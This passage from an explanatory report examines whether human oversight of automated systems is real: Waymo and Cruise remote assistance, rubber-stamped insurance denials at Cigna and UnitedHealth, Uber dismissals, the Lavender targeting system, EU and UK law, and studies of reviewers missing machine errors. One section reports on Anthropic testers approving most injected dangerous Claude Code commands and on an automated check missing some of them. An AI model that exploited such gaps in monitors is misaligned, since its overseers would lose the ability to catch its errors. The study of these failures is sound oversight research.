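For remote assistance, a bigger risk is that the scene changes while the agent is thinking, wherever the agent sits. The car is meant to guard against this by doing its own check before it acts. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case shows that this check can fail, at least when the advice is wrong about the law and the path ahead is physically clear.

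### Whether advice counts against autonomy

Waymo argues that its remote agents advise the cars rather than drive them. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, wrote that agents respond only when the car sends a request, that an exchange typically lasts seconds, and that the software makes the final decision. He therefore considered the raw number of requests "not material" to judging the software. Markey had compared remote staff to aircraft dispatchers, who are licensed and regulated. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish.

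Word choice has affected the political debate. Carter (2026), a Republican member of the House, asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines, and suggested that foreigners might be directly controlling vehicles on American streets. By Waymo's account they can't, because even the 2 mph tool was available only to its US team. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the department said it would respond to Carter.

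Markey accepts that remote staff generally don't steer, but argues that cars which often need guidance "still rely heavily on human intervention". He sees the safe stop as further evidence, because a car that has to pull over when it loses contact with its staff needed them to continue. In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, Markey (2026) wrote that the companies' silence about how often their cars need guidance "raises questions about their AVs' true level of autonomy".

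McNamara and Markey are largely talking about different claims. One is that the car does all its own driving, which remote assistance doesn't contradict. TÜV SÜD, an auditing firm that Waymo brought in, confirmed that the work of Waymo's agents fits the industry definition of assistance. The other is that the car completes its trips without human help, which it may be unable to do even if it is safe without its staff. A ride on which the car used an agent's advice to get past a blocked street counts against this second claim, even though the agent never touched a control.

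Waymo is right that the number of requests would overstate its dependence on people, because its software resolves most of them without human help. But Markey also asked how often human input changed the car's plan, which would have corrected for this, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

### Cruise in 2023

The same argument had already taken place over Cruise, which then had nearly 1,000 cars. Michigan Public (2023) recounts that The New York Times reported that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars requested help that often but received it less often. A spokesperson added that cars often opened a session proactively. Vogt had left by mid-November, with Cruise in trouble mainly over an accident involving a pedestrian and the company's later dealings with regulators.

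As noted earlier, Cruise's remote sessions took up 2–4% of the time and occurred every four to five miles. If its cars averaged 12 mph in city traffic, a session every 4.5 miles meant one about every 22 minutes, so each lasted roughly 27 to 54 seconds.

According to Gizmodo, Vogt also said that 2–4% was already "low enough" that reducing it much further would have little financial benefit. The drive-through companies had a similar financial reason to keep their workers.

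Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, took the figures as proof that the cars were only semi-autonomous. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he called the arrangement "basically just driver assist" with the assistant outside the car. Brad Templeton, who writes about robotaxis, countered in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that requests for help a few times an hour had nothing to do with safety and did not hurt the business.

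A person using driver assistance has to watch the road constantly and catch mistakes the car doesn't detect. A remote assistant usually sees a problem only after the software has detected it and sent a request. Marcus's comparison misses this difference, which makes the remotely assisted car more autonomous but also means that nobody is positioned to catch an error the software misses. Templeton's view is reasonable with respect to how often the software sends requests. A high rate shows that the software often detects its limits, but it is little evidence of how often the software makes errors it doesn't detect.

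### What staff numbers can rule out

The number of staff limits how much help the cars can receive, even if a company won't publish its request rate. An agent can give undivided attention to only one car at a time. With *A* agents on duty and *N* cars on the road, at most *A*/*N* of driving time can therefore receive undivided attention.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That caps remote help at an average of 70/3,000, or 2.3%, of each car's time, which is 84 seconds per hour. If a typical request takes 30 seconds, toward the short end of the estimate for Cruise, each car could get help almost three times an hour.

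This calculation assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road at once. Some will be charging or parked, which leaves remote staff more attention for the others, so the real cap is higher. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. If they averaged 15 mph, about 1,590 were on the road on average, and the cap rises to 4.4%.

The weekly totals also give limits that don't depend on a guess about speed. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week for 4 million miles and 400,000 rides.

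| Unit | Most attention available | Most 30-second requests |
|---|---|---|
| Car-hour, 3,000 cars on the road | 84 seconds | 2.8 per hour |
| Car-hour, 1,590 cars on the road | 159 seconds | 5.3 per hour |
| Mile | 10.6 seconds | One every 2.8 miles |
| Ride | 106 seconds | 3.5 per ride |

These numbers show that Waymo's cars are not under constant remote control. Constant control would take at least one agent for every moving car, or more than 1,500 people on duty. Waymo had roughly one agent for every 23 moving cars, so even a large error in its headcount wouldn't change the conclusion.

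Waymo's staffing could support up to one request every 2.8 miles, which is more frequent than the one session every four to five miles that Cruise reported. The actual rate must be lower, because agents who answer within seconds have to spend part of their shift waiting, and some of the 70 agents belong to the team that deals with collisions, police and tow trucks. But if agents spent only half their time on 30-second requests, the cars would still get help every 5.7 miles, not far from Cruise's rate. Waymo may well need much less help in 2026 than Cruise did in 2023, but that can't be inferred from its staffing.

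The cap also covers only requests that take up an agent's time. Cars could be sending many more than three an hour if the software resolves the rest before an agent looks at them. The cap doesn't rule out monitoring either, since one person can glance at dozens of screens. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis. The ratio would allow oversight in a loose sense, but Waymo says its agents don't do it.

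Averages can also hide surges in demand. Seventy agents may be enough for an ordinary day but too few if a few hundred cars all need help in the same quarter of an hour. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked intersections in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, as a crowd of more than 100,000 left a fireworks show. It is unclear whether a shortage of agents contributed to the trouble that night.

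The fleet had grown by about a third since February, according to the title of Small's article. With the same 70 agents, the cap would fall to about 1.8%. But Waymo told Markey that its staffing would change as the software improved and the service expanded, so the February headcount may not hold for the August fleet.

### The promised bill

When the investigation ended, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for remote staff's location and qualifications and for connection delays. The bill would also include "robust reporting requirements". No federal standard covers these matters, although California adopted its own rules in 2026. Markey does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December.

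Two other bills are easy to confuse with it. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) explains that it concerns robotaxis that get in the way of emergency crews. The AV Safety Data Act is older than the investigation. Mullin introduced it in the House in July 2025, and Markey introduced it in the Senate in January 2026. The bill would require companies to report miles traveled, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

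Data on stoppages would be useful because a car that can't get an answer from remote staff usually stops. But a car that slows down, receives advice within a few seconds and drives on might never appear in those data.

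## Human review that approves without checking

To change a machine's decision, a reviewer needs time to look at the case, information that isn't in the machine's answer, a real choice to approve or reject, and the freedom to reject without being punished. If an organization takes away any of these, its review can become nominal even if it never tells reviewers to stop checking.

### Cigna: too little time per case

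Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it accepts for each. Software approves claims that match the list and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denials. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

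In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

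According to a company scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation doesn't depend on the disputed average.

| Basis of the estimate | Seconds per denial | Denials per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Former doctor's description | 0.2 | 18,000 |
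| Average in internal documents | 1.2 | 3,000 |
| One doctor's total, if she did nothing else | 9.8 | about 370 |

Ten seconds may be enough for a reviewer to compare two codes with a policy, which the software has already done, but it isn't enough to read a patient's file.

Reading a patient's records can show that an insurer was wrong to refuse a claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the records and found the test justified.

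The speed also made many of these denials profitable. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200, it would have cost more than the denial saved.

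Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors signed the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because the plan's words did not allow it.

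That is a ruling on what the plan means. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account of the 1.2 seconds was true, so the order doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and let only three of the six plaintiffs continue with the challenge to PxDx. Cigna had submitted evidence that PxDx never processed the claims of the other three, who offered nothing to contradict it.

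By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients' request to represent a larger class. The court had earlier set a trial for November 30, 2027.

### Uber: no information except the machine's

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can't correct a machine's mistake if all the information they see came from that machine. Uber's account of how it dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud had this problem. Several of the drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, and argued that software had fired them.

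Uber replied that employees in its risk team in Kraków investigated such cases, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, and had not explained what its reviewers were qualified to judge.

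Requiring two reviewers doesn't help if both see the same flag and neither hears from the driver. A second reviewer adds protection only by examining different evidence or by judging the same evidence independently.

This case went further than the American ones because the court ruled on the dismissals themselves. But it ruled on what Uber could prove, and nobody measured how often the Kraków team disagreed with the software. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions and pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two of them the explanation that the appeal court had required.

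Reviewers may more often lack independent information as organizations use AI to write summaries as well as to produce flags and scores. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a model's text can mislead by leaving out relevant evidence even if every statement in it is correct. A police officer who checks a summary of a witness statement without reading the statement itself cannot notice such an omission.

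### Lavender: approval as the default

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army. Six anonymous intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

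According to these officers, the army first checked a sample of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90% of them right. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had picked each person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

On this account, reviewers stopped checking individuals because the system's average accuracy was good. The sample gave an error rate of roughly one in ten, but it couldn't be used to identify which of the other choices were wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the system has picked a woman, so every man wrongly on the list would pass.

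The army denied the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' testimony doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about the rules, because people under pressure can ignore them. But the two accounts of what the system was for can't both be right, and no court appears to have tested either.

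### UnitedHealth: a penalty for disagreeing

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages rehabilitation stays for older Americans with Medicare coverage through a private insurer. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents showed naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the software's estimate, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, was repeating earlier reporting by the health news site STAT.

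One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee had almost no room to disagree with the software. If it applied to the average over an employee's patients, keeping one person three days longer would have meant sending others home sooner.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labor that seems to rule out automated denials. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these physicians review each patient's clinical information individually. The company calls nH Predict a care-planning tool and denies that it makes coverage decisions.

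This answers the charge that software issues denials, but not the charge about the target. A coordinator under pressure to match the estimate can simply stop approving and pass the case on, without needing the power to deny anything. The patient's protection then depends on how the physician reviews the case, and there is no public figure for how often the physicians disagree.

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and others later joined the suit. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce its records on the performance, pay and discipline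 of care coordinators. UnitedHealth had wanted to produce such records only for medical directors. The order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The order also cites a 2024 US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase could have come from the software, naviHealth's stricter management, or both.

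The plaintiffs' more widely quoted allegation, that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, is weaker evidence. Some social media posts call this a "90% error rate" for the AI. But the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the denials that weren't appealed may have been much sounder. From these two figures alone, we can conclude only that at least 0.18% of all denials were wrong.

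The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on that question, and the *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1 moved the deadline to October 14.

### The legal reward for adding a person

State laws give American insurers a reason to put a doctor's name on a denial. California, for example, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A signature costs the insurer little and makes the denial look compliant. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

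In Europe, the incentive comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organization usually has to offer safeguards, including a way to reach a human and contest the decision. It must also explain the logic involved.

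Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes part in the decision, neither the article nor the duty to explain that goes with it applies. A company can therefore avoid several obligations by adding one employee who clicks "confirm".

Guidelines from European data protection authorities on Article 22, in force since 2018, state that an organization can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Uber drivers won on this basis. But a person who receives a refusal seldom knows what the reviewer saw or did, and needs that information to show that the review was nominal.

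In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also made it harder for companies to avoid rules on automated decisions by pointing to a human decision-maker. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score because it hadn't calculated it.

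The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the customer would otherwise be unprotected when one company produced the score and another acted on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

After SCHUFA, a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by placing a loan officer between the score and the customer. Whether the article applies depends on how closely the officer's decision follows the score. The ruling sets no threshold, so a bank that refuses 95% of low scorers might argue that the other 5% prove independent judgment. The override rate is natural evidence of how closely officers follow the score, but it is ambiguous.

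The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, says in its AI guidance that for involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, look at all the input data, consider other factors, and have the authority to go against the recommendation. Cigna's alleged procedure would fail to meet nearly all of these criteria.

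The same act also made automated decisions easier to use lawfully. Companies may generally make decisions this way if they inform people and let them contest the result before a human, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. A lender therefore has less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because it can now admit that its software decides. It still has some reason, since adding a reviewer avoids these safeguards.

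### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

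These requirements deal well with missing information and missing authority, but are less clear about workload and pressure. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no detection rate, so a system could have good explanations and a working override button while its reviewer has ten seconds and a target to meet. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such oversight is "effective". The act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a system like Lavender.

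Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the later dates, no company has to comply with it yet.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies follow them. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms well, which the experiments on reviewers in the next section give reason to doubt. If the assumption is wrong, the rules offer little protection, but an agency can still point to its human reviewer when someone objects to the software. In a passage quoted by Wilson and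 colleagues, Green writes that the rules then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms".

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags one claimant in ten for fraud. Without a human reviewer, the agency would have to defend that error rate. If it adds one, it can say that no claimant loses benefits without a human decision, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. But a reviewer who approves every flag doesn't protect claimants, and may even leave them worse off, since the agency might otherwise have dropped the software.

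Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review both claims.

Wilson and colleagues' argument about humanwashing concerns language more than policy. They trace the "loop" in "human in the loop" to engineering, where a remote operator receives information from a machine and sends back commands that change what it does. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only passing on information, usually without expecting any action. The phrase therefore lets a company suggest that a person has control when that person does little more than receive information. Wilson and colleagues argue that most decision software gives people no way to send back commands as the remote operator does.

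They also see a legal motive for companies to mention a human without saying what the person did. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

Wilson and colleagues test for humanwashing by asking whether the person has any evident effect. If the person has none, it is sensible to ask further questions. But a lack of visible effect, like a low override rate, doesn't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Placing a known mistake in the reviewer's queue can distinguish them, as a later section explains.

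A good reply to Green is that rules requiring human involvement give people something to enforce. The Uber drivers could challenge their dismissals only because Article 22 exists, and the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases have survived largely because the insurers promised that physicians would make the decisions. Without that law and those promises, the companies could have automated the same decisions openly.

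The strength of this reply depends on how often anyone enforces the rules. Enforcement has been slow so far. The Cigna patients sued in 2023 and can't expect a trial before late 2027, and the Uber drivers won mainly a right to information. Most people never get as far as a lawsuit, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Requiring evidence in advance, as Green demands, would protect the other 95%, whom lawsuits mostly don't protect.

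### When quick approval is reasonable

A review can take only a few seconds and still be a real check, because some questions are that quick to answer. For example, a person looking at a clear picture can see whether a parked robotaxi is empty.

It also matters whether the unchecked decision is an approval or a denial. An insurer that approves claims in bulk risks paying for some unnecessary tests, but it can measure and afford that loss. If it denies claims in bulk, patients bear the consequences of its mistakes and may not know that a mistake occurred. Cigna says it designed PxDx to speed up approvals, and there is little to object to when the software approves a claim. UnitedHealth's rule that coordinators may approve but not deny follows the same logic, provided that no target discourages them from approving.

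Even for denials, a full review of each case can cost more than it is worth. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, *d* the reviewer's detection rate, *L* the harm that a wrong decision causes and *r* the cost of a review. Reviewing a case is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*.

If the machine errs 5% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of its errors and a review costs $200, review is worth its cost only when the average harm from a mistake exceeds $5,000. A wrongly refused vitamin D test does far less harm than that if the patient has already had the test and loses only its price. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, therefore had a point when he told ProPublica that reviewing every such denial by hand would be inefficient. Review is much easier to justify when a mistake may force an elderly patient to leave a nursing facility too early.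 When the decision is whether to bomb a target, no plausible cost of review would justify limiting it to 20 seconds.

The formula doesn't justify what Cigna allegedly did, though. If a claim is too small to review, the insurer can pay it, as Cigna used to do. Where the law and the contract allow, it can instead refuse the claim automatically and say so. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, have software that automatically blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, which implied that someone with medical training had judged the patient's case.

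Cigna's better defense is that doctors had already used their judgment when they wrote the coverage policies. A well-researched policy, applied consistently, may well produce better decisions than a tired doctor reading files. But writing a policy, like labeling training data, happens before the case arrives, so it can make the machine's decisions more accurate but doesn't make them human decisions.

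## How often human reviewers catch machine errors

The same override rate can hide very different detection rates. Let *e* be the share of machine outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. The override rate is then

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term counts errors that reviewers catch, and the second counts correct outputs that they reject by mistake. Two hypothetical lenders show why the total says so little:

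| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error rate, *e* | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate, *d* | 90% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate, *f* | 0.2% | 0% |
| Override rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Missed errors, as a share of all outputs | 0.2% | 8% |

Reviewers at both lenders approve about 98% of outputs, but the machine errors they let through make up 40 times as large a share of all outputs at lender B as at the other lender.

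The override rate is more useful once someone separately measures the machine's error rate, *e*. Reviewers must override a decision to correct it, so the share of all decisions that are uncorrected errors is at least *e* minus the override rate. For lender B, that minimum is 10% − 2%, or 8%.

If reviewers correctly fix every error they catch, they reduce the total number of mistakes only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose they catch half of all errors. If the machine errs 10% of the time, they can wrongly reject up to 5.6% of its correct outputs and still help. If it errs 1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. A reviewer who reduced mistakes in an early version of a system can therefore add mistakes to a later, more accurate version. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, though, and a reviewer who often stops harmless payments may still be worth having if the occasional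 fraud is expensive enough.

### Coding agents and approval fatigue

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The rate reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It may have risen because the agent proposed better commands or because users checked them less.

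Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

To measure how often reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who got through that many prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

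Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that was about to replace most permission prompts by default. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed (5%), a lower rate than for the commands it blocked. Adding the testers' approval to the automated check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and a developer whose company's database is at stake may read more carefully. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

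The study also shows that the 97% approval rate is weak evidence about safety. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. Those catches would make up less than half a percent of the prompts they reject.

Approval rates also leave out the commands that nobody reviews. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that about half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically allow some commands. If users turn prompts off because of fatigue, the approval rate covers only the prompts that remain.

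### Experts who receive wrong advice

People who click through prompts in the middle of another job might be unusually poor reviewers. Medical experiments test trained specialists whose only task is to judge the case.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually from a simulated system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

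| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Expected correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The last column combines the other two for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 28 out of 40. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Only the very experienced radiologists scored higher than the simulated software, and the difference was slight.

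An error rate of 30% is probably much higher than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would catch a real product's errors. Radiologists might be less alert to rarer errors, or they might learn a product's weaknesses after months of using it.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. Each group had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually inclined to disregard the AI could have affected the result.

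Some of this deference has little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the participants less accurate regardless of the label.

Recent experiments report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which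 the AI was right, so the share of wrong AI estimates that misled experts must be higher. Time pressure left the rate at about 7% but made the resulting estimates less accurate.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%. The experiment didn't test whether people notice problems that the AI fails to mention, though noticing them is often a reviewer's job.

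Results were also fairly reassuring in a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because the definition covers only readings that were less accurate with AI than without it, which leaves out mistakes the pathologist would have made alone.

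### Overriding the wrong decisions

Reviewers can disagree with a machine often and still fail to filter out its errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

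About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without AI they had tended to favor women, but with the generic model they favored men. But even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

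Overrides don't remove the discrimination if people reject discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice, which in the formula means *d* is no higher than *f*. Such a high override rate would still look like vigorous oversight in a log.

However, the participants had a reason to follow the generic model. It predicted applicants' performance better than the fair one, with an accuracy of about 92% against 85% in the researchers' tests, and participants earned more by choosing people who performed well. This incentive may make the experiment more realistic. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that wants its staff to catch discrimination has to tell them that it counts as an error and pay them accordingly.

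### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

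The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment included in the analysis found both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

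The AI was wrong on 27% of the bird images, but only 10% of the final answers were wrong, so people must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, people's overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment.

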